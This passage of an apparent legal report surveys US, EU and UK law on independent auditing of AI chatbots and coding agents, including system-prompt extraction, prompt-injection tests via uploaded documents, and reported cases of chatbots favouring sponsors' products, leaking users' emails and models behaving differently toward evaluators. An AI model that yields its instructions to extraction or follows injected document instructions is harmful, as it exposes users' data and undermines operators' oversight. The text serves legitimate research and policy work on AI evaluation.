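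Doximity's counterclaims also made the suit riskier for OpenEvidence. Doximity accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", as quoted in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). In May 2026 the court let Doximity add claims about allegedly misleading statements. The parties paused the case for mediation at the end of June, and *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 20 October that they had settled.

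### The position of an independent auditor

Suppose an auditor suspects that a medical chatbot's hidden instructions favour one company's drugs. The auditor has a real account, sells no competing product, and wants to publish the instructions to protect patients.

Using a real account makes the biggest difference, because it removes the best evidence of improper means under trade secret law and much of the argument that the auditor had no permission to enter. But OpenEvidence reserves its full version for healthcare professionals, so an auditor without medical qualifications would have to recruit a doctor. The doctor should send the questions personally, because borrowing a login creates a separate risk under the CFAA.

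An auditor who doesn't compete with the developer can still be sued, because none of the main claims requires the defendant to be a rival. Not competing mostly limits what the developer could recover, since the auditor has no proceeds from competing sales to hand over. It also matters in criminal law, because although the federal crime of trade secret theft covers attempts, prosecutors must show that the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and an ordinary safety audit isn't meant to do that.

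The Defend Trade Secrets Act has no general exception for safety research, but it protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This could protect an auditor who tells a regulator about instructions that appear to break advertising rules, but it would not cover posting them online.

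The auditor's right to publish depends mostly on how they obtained the text. If they used proper means and owed no duty of secrecy, trade secret law lets them disclose it. If a court found the means improper, publication would be a further violation, and a costly one because it would destroy the secret. The developer might also ask a judge to stop publication, but in *Ford v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge refused to stop a website operator from publishing Ford's confidential documents because doing so would violate the First Amendment. The ruling did not protect the operator from a later claim for damages.

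The contract risk hardly changes, because a ban on circumventing protective measures applies to researchers as well as competitors.

Defending a suit could be a serious burden even if the auditor eventually won. OpenEvidence asked the court to order Pathway to hand over its internal messages and every version of its source code. A developer suing an auditor might similarly demand test logs, drafts and correspondence with people who helped.

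An auditor can avoid much of this by testing the chatbot's answers instead of extracting its prompt. They could submit pairs of medical questions that differ only in the drug's manufacturer and compare the recommendations. This is close to the benchmarking that OpenEvidence called widely accepted. The comparison could show that the answers favour a company, but not whether the prompt, the training or the research database was responsible.

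Extracting the system prompt might answer that question, if the extracted text is genuine. A prompt the chatbot made up is not the developer's trade secret, but publishing it as genuine could lead to a defamation claim. The auditor should therefore repeat the request in fresh conversations and check whether the chatbot's behavior matches the text.

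## European Union law: a right to study software and terms for outside evaluators

American courts have usually enforced bans on reverse engineering against users who accepted them. European Union law voids part of such a ban, because anyone entitled to use a program has a right to study how it works. The EU has also written rules for outside testing of AI models, but these mostly help evaluators whom a developer or regulator has chosen.

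Some of this law consists of directives, which set goals that each member state must meet through its own law, so a researcher relies on the national version. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly.

### The right to study a program

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009) replaced the 1991 Software Directive with a consolidated text. SCL's *Court of Justice rules that software buyers can decompile programs* (2021) describes the relevant provisions of the two directives as substantively identical, so rulings on the 1991 version still matter.

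Article 5(3) lets a person with a right to use a copy of a program "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" to work out the ideas behind it, without the copyright owner's permission. They must do this while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as they are entitled to. Any contract term that contradicts this right is void.

In *SAS Institute Inc. v World Programming Ltd* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a licence could restrict the right to study software. SAS sold statistical software that ran scripts written in SAS's own language, and World Programming wanted to sell a program that ran the same scripts. World Programming bought copies of SAS's Learning Edition and clicked to accept a licence that allowed only non-production use. It then studied how the software behaved when run and wrote a program that gave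 nearly the same outputs for the same inputs.

The court held that SAS could not use the licence to stop this study, even though World Programming's purpose went beyond what the licence allowed, because the licence permitted the acts themselves, such as loading and running the program. The court also held that copyright in a program doesn't protect what the program does, because that would make it possible "to monopolise ideas". In *Davidson v. Jung*, however, an American court enforced a similar click-through ban against volunteers who had logged a game's traffic.

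But the court relied on the fact that World Programming had never seen SAS's source code or tried to reconstruct it. It warned that a competitor who obtained the relevant code and used it to write similar elements could infringe copyright. The study right also doesn't excuse infringing the owner's exclusive rights, which include the rights to translate and alter the program. The study right therefore protects observing a program as it runs much more clearly than decompiling it.

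### When a user may decompile

Decompiling a program means converting its machine code back into something close to the original source. The directive treats this as copying and translation, which normally need permission.

Article 6 makes an exception that lets someone decompile a program to get the information they need to make an independent program work with it. They may decompile only the necessary parts, and only if the information isn't already readily available. They may not use what they learn for any other purpose, or share it unless compatibility requires it. A contract can't remove this exception, but it is of little use to an auditor who wants to publish a report.

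In *Top System v. Belgium* (2021), the Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting the conditions of Article 6. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment agency, used software that Top System had developed. According to CMS's *Decompilation, defences and copyright*, Selor admitted decompiling part of it to disable a defective function.

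IPPT's *The lawful purchaser of a computer program may decompile that program* explains that the purchaser may decompile only as far as correcting errors requires and may not use the result for anything else. The contract also matters more for this right than for the study right. The law firm Wiggin notes that a contract can't ban the correction of errors but can regulate how the purchaser does it.

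In November 2026, Claude Code sent some users' email addresses to websites. A European customer who wanted to stop this could plausibly have called it an error and decompiled the program to find and disable the code responsible. That argument would be harder to make about the hidden date marks, because they worked as Anthropic intended. *Top System* does not clearly allow the customer in either case to decompile the program just to write about it.

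### Trade secrets and digital locks

The EU's definition of a trade secret, as WIPO summarizes it, closely resembles the American one, so a prompt that every customer can read in the installed files probably wouldn't qualify as a trade secret in the EU either.

Even if the prompt qualifies as a trade secret, Chapter II of the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive makes it lawful to learn the secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. The same applies to a product that a person lawfully possesses, if that person is "free from any legally valid duty" to limit what they learn.

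A developer could argue that its terms of service create such a duty. An evaluator could reply that the condition may not apply to a product anyone can get, such as Claude Code. The evaluator could also argue that a void term can't create a valid duty, so a developer can't use its terms to turn the study that Article 5(3) protects into trade secret theft. This second argument wouldn't help someone who decompiled the program for a purpose the Software Directive doesn't allow.

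The Trade Secrets Directive also protects people who reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression, or who expose wrongdoing to protect the public interest. Unlike the American protection for confidential reports to officials and lawyers, these protections can cover publication. A court would still have to decide whether a particular disclosure qualified.

EU law on digital locks is more lenient than Section 1201 when the locked work is a computer program. The Software Directive requires member states to act against people who distribute, or hold for commercial purposes, tools whose sole intended purpose is unauthorized circumvention. It doesn't require them to ban circumvention itself. A general debugger or logging proxy has other purposes, so the rule on tools should not cover it.

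For other copyrighted works, a 2001 directive does ban circumvention itself. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the Court of Justice applied that stricter directive to video games because they contain graphics and sound as well as code. A developer that encrypted its system prompt could argue that the prompt is ordinary text rather than part of a program. If a court agreed, a researcher could break the law by decrypting the prompt. The EU has no direct equivalent of the American exemption for security research.

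### Unpacking and logging a coding agent

The Court of Justice does not appear to have applied the Software Directive to an AI agent, so the table below is inferred from the directive's text and the two rulings.

| What the researcher does | Likely position under the Software Directive |
|---|---|
| Runs the agent and logs its requests | Protected, and the terms can't forbid it |
| Searches the installed files for readable prompts | Probably protected |
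| Reconstructs the source from bundled code | Needs permission, except for compatibility or to correct an error |
| Alters the client to switch off a check | Needs permission, except to correct an error |
| Asks the hosted agent for its instructions | Not covered |
| Publishes a description of how the program works | Not restricted, unless the information came from decompiling for compatibility |

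Logging fits the study right best, because the researcher runs the program normally and observes what it sends. Searching the files is slightly less certain to qualify. The researcher only displays text that the developer delivered, so nothing is decompiled. But a developer could object that reading code isn't the same as observing how a program functions, and World Programming never read any code.

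OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms already allow reverse engineering that the law protects, so a European researcher may not need to ask a court to void any of those terms. Terms that choose California law could complicate this, though EU consumers generally keep the mandatory protections of their home country.

The right to study software doesn't guarantee a researcher an account. It belongs to people with a right to use a copy of the program, and a developer could argue that a researcher it has banned no longer has that right to use. Even if the ban were unlawful, the researcher would have to persuade the developer or a court to reverse it before testing the agent again.

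*SAS* also helps show how much of a prompt a researcher can quote. The court held that individual keywords, commands and options in a software manual are not an author's creation, although the way an author chooses and combines them can be. On that reasoning, copyright would probably protect a long prompt but not a single short rule, much as in the United States. The EU has no general fair use defence. National laws allow quotation for criticism or review, but only from works that the public can lawfully access, which favours quoting a prompt from an installed program over one from a leak.

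These rights are of little help in studying prompts that stay on a server. The Software Directive protects people who use a copy of a program, but a customer of a hosted agent receives answers rather than a copy. The directive's rule voiding some contract terms therefore doesn't apply to a ban on extracting a hosted prompt.

The Trade Secrets Directive may even favour the developer. Arcidiacono (2016) quotes its rule against unauthorized access to electronic files under the secret holder's control, a description that fits a hosted prompt fairly well. The researcher could reply that the chatbot is a product available to the public and that asking it questions is a form of testing. OpenEvidence's lawsuits in the United States left much the same argument undecided. Member states also have their own criminal hacking laws, and a draft law in Latvia would relax that country's rules for some researchers.

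### What the AI Act lets the Commission inspect

The European Commission can inspect what stays on the server. The AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, and the Commission's AI Office enforces those duties. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying, if the information the office requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause.

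The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work and can demand access to the model, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far such access can go. The access may cover the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also order the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluation. That would make it harder for the developer to recognize evaluators and treat them differently from ordinary customers, which auditors with registered accounts can't easily prevent.

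The Commission normally chooses its experts through an open call but can appoint members of the Act's scientific panel directly. It considers whether candidates share owners, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. Experts must keep business secrets confidential, so one who read a hosted system prompt couldn't simply publish it. A researcher can apply to become an expert but can't require the Commission to open an evaluation.

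Article 92 covers models, whereas an agent's scaffolding is part of what the Act calls an AI system. Access to the hosting infrastructure would probably reveal instructions that a server adds, but the article doesn't clearly cover a program on a customer's laptop.

Amendments published on 24 July 2026 narrowed this gap (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amended text makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model (European Commission, *Article 75*). Claude Code and Codex both fit that description. National authorities normally supervise coding agents that a company builds on somebody else's model.

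The amendments also gave the AI Office new powers under Article 75a, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The Office can order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also inspect business premises in the EU and appoint outside experts and auditors.

The start dates are easy to confuse because the same amendments postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

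| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Office's new powers over AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Detailed rules on access and experts | 10 August 2026 |

Cooley confirms that the amendments did not delay enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. Digital Policy Alert gives the date for the new powers over AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the date for the detailed rules.

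The new powers may have limited effect on coding agents, because the AI Office can use them only to enforce duties that the Act imposes. An ordinary coding agent probably isn't a high-risk system, and the Act contains little about the prompts or permission checks of systems that aren't high-risk. But a researcher who finds evidence of a violation can file a complaint, and the AI Office may use its powers in response even before it opens a formal investigation. The researcher's logs could be useful evidence at that stage.

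### The promise not to retaliate

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer to protecting outside evaluators. Independent experts drafted it to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act, and signing is voluntary. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to developers of models that pose systemic risk.

These developers promise to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. The access includes the model's reasoning, where available, and a version with the fewest safety measures. Developers need not provide this access for a model that is no riskier than one already judged safe. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without express permission.

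The developers also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The chapter doesn't define technical retaliation, but suspending an account is the obvious example. The promise applies as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer expressly allows it.
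2. They don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't share it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They don't deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
4. They don't use their findings to threaten anyone. Disclosure on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat.
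5. They follow the developer's public procedure for reporting flaws. The developer can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

Careful researchers could meet most of these conditions. The last restricts their freedom to publish, but it is unusually favourable to them because it also limits the developer's power to delay publication.

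Qualifying as an evaluator is harder. The chapter defines "independent external" broadly enough to include an individual with no financial or managerial ties to the developer. But the promise refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means those whom the developer has selected and given access. A researcher who tests the same model through an ordinary subscription could argue for a broader reading, since the chapter calls for interpretation in light of its purpose. Relying on that argument would be risky, because OpenAI's usage policies still ban "unsolicited safety testing", and testing by a researcher whom OpenAI hasn't selected is presumably unsolicited.

 

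The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the promise not to retaliate against researchers. Meta and the major Chinese developers are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but the Act doesn't forbid retaliation against researchers.

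A researcher might struggle to enforce the promise in court, because the Code is a voluntary way for companies to show a regulator that they comply with the law. Complaining to the AI Office may work better, since a signatory that punished an evaluator would weaken its claim to follow the Code. The AI Office has also been consulting experts on how independent and qualified evaluators should be, according to a European Commission call for workshop participants.

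The chapter covers scaffolding only in part. It applies to models, not AI systems, but it tells developers to consider the software around a model when they assess the model's risks. Tests must use scaffolding equivalent to what the developer expects customers to use, and the developer must give the AI Office the system prompt.

Some outside evaluators can see the system prompt too. Before releasing a model, a developer must usually have independent evaluators test it and give them the information they need, including the system prompt, as appropriate for the test. The evaluators must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. But the promise not to retaliate appears in a different part of the chapter, which covers monitoring models already on the market. That part gives evaluators access to models and their reasoning but doesn't mention system prompts. It is therefore unclear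 whether the promise protects the evaluators who are given the system prompt before release.

The chapter concentrates on systemic risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control, so a study of whether Claude Code favours certain companies' products would probably fall outside its scope.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

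For large online platforms, the EU has gone further and made researcher access a legal duty. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data to study systemic risks. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, but they can work for either a university or a nonprofit. A national regulator can also require a platform to give approved researchers data that isn't public.

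The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. The fine covered three violations: X's restrictions on researchers' access to data, its paid blue checkmarks and its inadequate archive of advertisements. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2025) reports that X's terms of service barred researchers from independently collecting public information, for example by scraping. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (European Audiovisual Observatory) reports that the Commission also objected to obstacles in X's own procedure for granting access. The Commission gave X 90 working days to correct the problems with researcher access and the advertising archive.

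Facebook relied on a similar ban against the NYU researchers, and the American regulator declined to settle that dispute. In the EU, such a ban can violate Article 40, and the Commission can fine the platform for it.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released a document about the decision, which they called a "secret censorship ruling", according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, which points out that the law requires publication anyway. But the part about researchers concerns access to data and doesn't require X to remove anything.

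The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right, and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act would help only a little with AI agents, even on a platform it covers. Researchers could use it to collect the replies that Grok posts publicly on X, including any like those about "white genocide" in May 2025, but not to demand the system prompt behind them, because platforms have to explain how their algorithms work to regulators, not to researchers.

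## The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act and a proposed defence for researchers

The UK kept the EU's right to study software after Brexit. But a researcher who goes beyond an installed program to examine the developer's server may commit a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, even with good motives. The government has promised to change this for some security researchers, but the plan that emerged in 2026 would protect few of them, and probably nobody who questions an AI agent about its instructions.

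### The section 1 offence

In the mid-1980s hackers broke into Prestel, an early online service run by British Telecom. No law dealt with hacking, so prosecutors charged them with forgery, but the country's highest court ruled that the forgery law did not apply. Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* largely in response to the break-in, according to Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who wants the law reformed. He was speaking in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024).

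Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function in order to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and they know it is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that kind of access or has consent from somebody who is.

The offence doesn't require the person to succeed, so Pathway's argument that its co-founder obtained nothing from OpenEvidence's chatbot would not be a defence to a section 1 charge. Prosecutors would still have to prove that he knew he lacked permission.

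The Act has no exception for research or the public interest. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. He had donated to a tsunami appeal online, begun to suspect that the website was fake, and altered the web address to test it. The judge expressed regret but fined him £400.

Prosecutors can decide not to bring a case, but this protects researchers only informally. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who entered a criminal's network during an investigation and later raised this with a senior police officer. The officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Industry groups reply that a company can't get insurance or instruct its staff on that basis.

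### Installed programs and hosted agents

An auditor who reads an agent's files on their own laptop faces little risk under section 1. Authorisation under the Act depends on who is entitled to control access to the program or data, not on who owns the computer, so a developer could argue that its licence reserves that control. The auditor would have a good reply: the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 contains Britain's version of the EU right to observe, study and test a program, which likewise overrides contract terms. Even if a judge preferred the developer's reading, prosecutors would struggle to show that the auditor knew the access was unauthorised.

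That right under copyright law doesn't authorise anyone to enter a server. A customer has consent to send an agent ordinary messages, but British courts consider whether consent covers the particular kind of access. In a 1999 House of Lords case, an American Express employee was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her but had no authority to open others, although the same system held them all. A developer could similarly argue that a customer who is allowed to chat with the agent has no authority to read its system prompt.

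The Act counts having data displayed as access to it, which seems to cover a model printing its instructions. Terms that ban prompt extraction would weaken the auditor's position, since they suggest that the developer refused consent and that the auditor knew this. American courts have mostly declined to treat a breach of such terms as a crime. The auditor could still argue, as under the CFAA, that customers have permission to type into the chat box. No British court appears to have ruled on this argument.

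An auditor who sends messages from Britain can commit an offence under the Act even if the server is abroad. The Act gives developers no right to sue, but English law allows private prosecutions, so a company could prosecute an auditor itself. It is also an offence to supply a program or data believing that somebody will probably use it to break the Act, which an auditor would need to consider before publishing a working extraction prompt.

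### The campaign for a defence

Computer Weekly dates the current campaign to reform the Act to January 2020, when reformers warned that it could criminalise cyber security professionals. A coalition called the CyberUp Campaign wrote to the prime minister that June. CyberUp's *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity* (2021) objects that section 1 distinguishes only between authorised and unauthorised access, although some research has to start before anyone has clearly given permission. For example, someone studying a criminal's server can't realistically ask the criminal for permission. Under CyberUp's proposed defence, a court would consider whether the likely benefits outweighed the likely harms, whether the person took reasonable steps to limit the risk, and whether they acted in good faith and were competent to do the work.

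In 2022, peers proposed a different defence in an amendment reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022). It would have covered tests that the system's owner would have agreed to if they had known the circumstances, and tests necessary for detecting crime. The first part would have given an auditor little protection if the AI developer's terms banned extraction, because the developer would have already indicated that it would not agree.

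In 2023 a review led by Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended a public-interest defence. The idea has since had cross-party support. When peers reintroduced an amendment in March 2026, Lord Cameron of Lochiel said the Conservatives supported its intentions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

Much of the argument has since moved to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for providers of essential services. In evidence published by UK Parliament, CyberUp argued that to meet those duties, companies would need vulnerability researchers, but that the 1990 Act criminalised much of their work. CyberUp warned that companies might buy the work abroad instead.

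MPs proposed a review of the Act in February 2026. One of their clauses, reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18*, concerned a defence for vulnerability research in the public interest. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill* reports that the MPs withdrew their proposals after the minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the question was now how to reform the Act, not whether to.

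### The government's plan of 2026

In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, promised a defence for researchers who met "certain safeguards". In May 2026 the government included the reform in a National Security Bill announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. People briefed on the plan then described the safeguards to The Record, and these were much more restrictive than campaigners had hoped.

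The defence would cover only scanning, or sending requests to computers on the internet to find out what software they run and whether that software has known weaknesses. Commercial services such as Shodan already do this continuously from outside Britain. A researcher would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming that it was real or finding out how serious it was, although owners often want that proof before fixing a flaw.

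Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, which grants chartered status to cyber security professionals, would qualify for the defence. They would have to do the tests themselves and could not direct anyone else to do them.

Critics say the proposed defence would protect about 300 of 69,600 practitioners, or about 0.4%. Officials told The Record's unnamed sources that about 300 people hold the accreditation. The Record also cites a government figure of "nearly 70,000" people employed in the sector. *Policy Pulse* gives the figure as 69,600 and attributes the comparison to an analysis presented at the CyberUK conference.

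The percentage is only a rough guide, because the total includes many people who never test anyone else's systems, and so don't need the defence, and leaves out academics and hobbyists who do test them. More people might seek accreditation if it brought legal protection, while some of the present 300 may not be British. Even so, the few hundred people who could use the defence are a small group, whichever total they are compared with.

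The government is reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. British companies answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no trouble prosecuting hackers. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, said it was still refining the proposal, so the terms that reach Parliament may differ from those The Record described.

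### Amendment 164

Clement-Jones and three other peers tabled Amendment 164 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Lords. According to the text in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, ministers would have to publish a review of whether a defence is necessary or desirable within 12 months of the Bill's passage. The amendment would not itself create a defence, although its heading refers to a "statutory defence for cyber security activities". Ministers would have to consider researchers acting in good faith, possible safeguards, and the laws of other countries, and then tell Parliament whether they intended to propose anything.

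*Policy Pulse* reported that week that the Lords committee had sat on 1 and 3 September 2026 without reaching the amendment and had one more sitting scheduled, for 9 September. It is unclear whether the committee debated Amendment 164 that day. As a Grand Committee, it could not vote, so it could not have added the amendment if even one member objected. Members usually withdraw a contested amendment and bring it back at the next stage.

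The Bill was still in progress on 19 October, when the government proposed a new amendment on AI-related security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Even if Amendment 164 passes, section 1 will apply to researchers as it does now until Parliament legislates again.

### Latvia's draft and Portugal's law

Latvia's Ministry of Defence proposed a broader permission on 29 July 2026. Its draft would let anyone look for vulnerabilities in the systems of essential and important service providers and of critical infrastructure operators. They could access data only as far as the search required. Their actions would have to be necessary for finding, verifying and reporting the flaw, and could not disproportionately burden the system or endanger its data or operation.

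The draft does not mention the researcher's intent. *Policy Pulse* criticises it for protecting "outcomes, not intent", because a careful researcher could lose protection if a fragile system crashed. In its explanatory note, the ministry also resolves doubts in favour of the system's owner and tells researchers not to use a flaw to check its impact. One argument for this approach is that a hospital whose records go offline suffers the same harm whatever the tester intended. But the researcher then bears the risk of faults that nobody outside the hospital could have known about.

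The draft wouldn't amend Latvia's criminal law either. According to the note, research that follows the rules would not count as the crime of arbitrary access, but prosecutors and courts don't have to accept that. When the consultation closed on 28 August, the text still needed approval from the government and parliament. It is unclear whether the draft has advanced since.

Portugal already has a defence, added to its cybercrime law by a decree of December 2025, under which some unauthorised access is not punishable. The researcher's only aim must be to find vulnerabilities they did not create and improve security by disclosing them, and they may not profit beyond normal professional pay. They must report what they find at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, keep it confidential, and delete it within ten days of the fix. They must not disrupt the service, cause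 damage, or use certain techniques such as phishing and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information).

| | British plan, as reported | Latvian draft | Portuguese law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Accredited British nationals | Anyone | Anyone |
| What they may do | Scan, and stop at the first sign of a flaw | Find, verify and report flaws | What is strictly necessary to find flaws |
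| Does intent matter? | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Do effects matter? | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| Faults other than security flaws | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### How these designs would treat an auditor

Suppose a bank puts an AI agent on its website to help customers. An auditor wants to know whether a hidden instruction in an uploaded document can make the agent reveal someone else's account details, so the auditor asks the agent for its system prompt to see its instructions about uploads.

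Accreditation would help the police, who could check a name against a list. It would also exclude most people likely to do this work, such as a foreign researcher at a British university. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that such rules "criminalise the individual, not the act". Even an accredited auditor would be little better off, because conversing with an agent does not count as scanning. The duty to stop would also prevent the auditor from repeating the request to check that the prompt was genuine.

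The British plan also does not address auditors who use AI agents to run their tests. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit treated a shopping agent as its user's tool. A British court could similarly conclude that the accredited person had done the testing personally, but the plan's ban on directing others suggests the opposite.

Latvia's draft would suit the auditor's questions fairly well if the bank were Latvian, since a few messages put hardly any load on a server. Its effect tests are harder to satisfy when the agent can act, because a test document might lead it to cancel a payment or email a customer, and the auditor can't reliably predict what it will do. A rule based on the auditor's precautions, such as using a test account with invented data, would be fairer, and CyberUp's proposal comes closest to that. Portugal's ban on social engineering probably doesn't cover the auditor's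 deception of a chatbot, because the term usually means deceiving people.

If the auditor instead suspects that the agent steers customers towards the bank's own expensive loans, none of these designs would help, because such steering isn't a security flaw. The auditor could ask the agent ordinary questions and compare its answers without needing a defence, but extracting the instructions behind those answers might break section 1.

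The Data Protection Act 2018 already contains a broader model. It makes it a crime to obtain personal data without the consent of the organisation that holds it, but gives a defence to anyone who proves that doing so was justified in the public interest. A similar defence in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act could cover research into hidden commercial bias as well as security flaws. However, an auditor would not know whether a court agreed until after being charged.

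## The call for a safe harbor for AI evaluation

Developers could protect researchers without waiting for legislation, by promising not to sue them or close their accounts over good-faith work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked the major AI companies to make both promises. The paper's 23 authors include Reid Southen, the artist whose accounts Midjourney closed. They released it in March 2024 with an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates.

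The proposed safe harbor would protect research into any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids, including biased or hateful output. Its scope is much wider than that of the American copyright exemption or the British, Latvian and Portuguese rules, which cover security flaws.

### What seven companies offered in 2024

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compares the public policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. It covers researcher access programmes, bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) and promises not to sue, as well as whether each company explained how it enforced its rules and whether it let users appeal.

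None of the seven companies fully protected the research the authors had in mind. Anthropic and Meta promised not to sue over security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks on its models if testers reported the results, but it did not promise not to sue. The authors found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

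In January 2024, OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor from security research to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The researchers who made the proposal considered this the closest thing to a full legal safe harbor, though they weren't sure what it covered. They had emailed OpenAI to ask which research its usage policy allowed and received no reply.

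The paper's evidence that company policies deter research is weaker than its comparison of the policies. The authors knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity. The rest of the evidence came from their informal conversations with each other and with colleagues. Some researchers reportedly chose milder tests than they thought necessary, or shared findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that researchers may also fear losing the chance of a job at these companies.

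The paper acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who never started such research, so it can't show how many projects the policies prevented. The same lack of evidence hurt that year's petition for a copyright exemption.

### The legal and technical promises

Under the paper's model wording for a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It gives up claims under the DMCA, waives any terms of service that would forbid the research, and declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company agrees to make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

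The paper describes the safe harbor as protection from civil claims only, because a company can't waive criminal law. But a company's declaration that the research is authorized could help a researcher facing a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would not help someone whose tests make an image generator produce pictures that are illegal to create.

A company that keeps this promise can still close the researcher's account, as Facebook did to the NYU team. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any it had wrongly suspended. It also could not restrict research because it conflicts with the company's interests. The proposal's summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute lists rate limits as another obstacle the technical safe harbor should address.

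In return, researchers would test only the systems a company had listed and avoid disrupting them. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

### Who would decide what counts as good faith

The paper's most important condition for the legal safe harbor was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary. But a court is too slow to help someone whose account the company closes halfway through a study, so the paper suggested two other procedures for accounts.

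Under one proposal, the company would let universities and nonprofits choose the researchers. Each institution would receive its own API keys, approve its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social media data.

The other procedure combines advance registration with appeals:

1. The researcher registers their name, institution, API key, topic and timetable before starting.
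2. If the company flags the account, it looks for a registration. If there is none, it may suspend the account.
3. If there is one, the company checks whether it recognizes the institution, whether the flagged messages fit the plan, and whether the researcher has published any flaws too early.
4. If the company still has concerns, it may suspend the account and explain why to the institution. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

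This procedure would have done little for Southen, who has no institution listed on the paper. It would also exclude Thereallo, the developer who found the hidden marks in Claude Code's requests. Under the proposal, the list of institutions would include nonprofits as well as universities, but people working alone would still need a listed institution to vouch for them.

### From the proposal to HackerOne's framework

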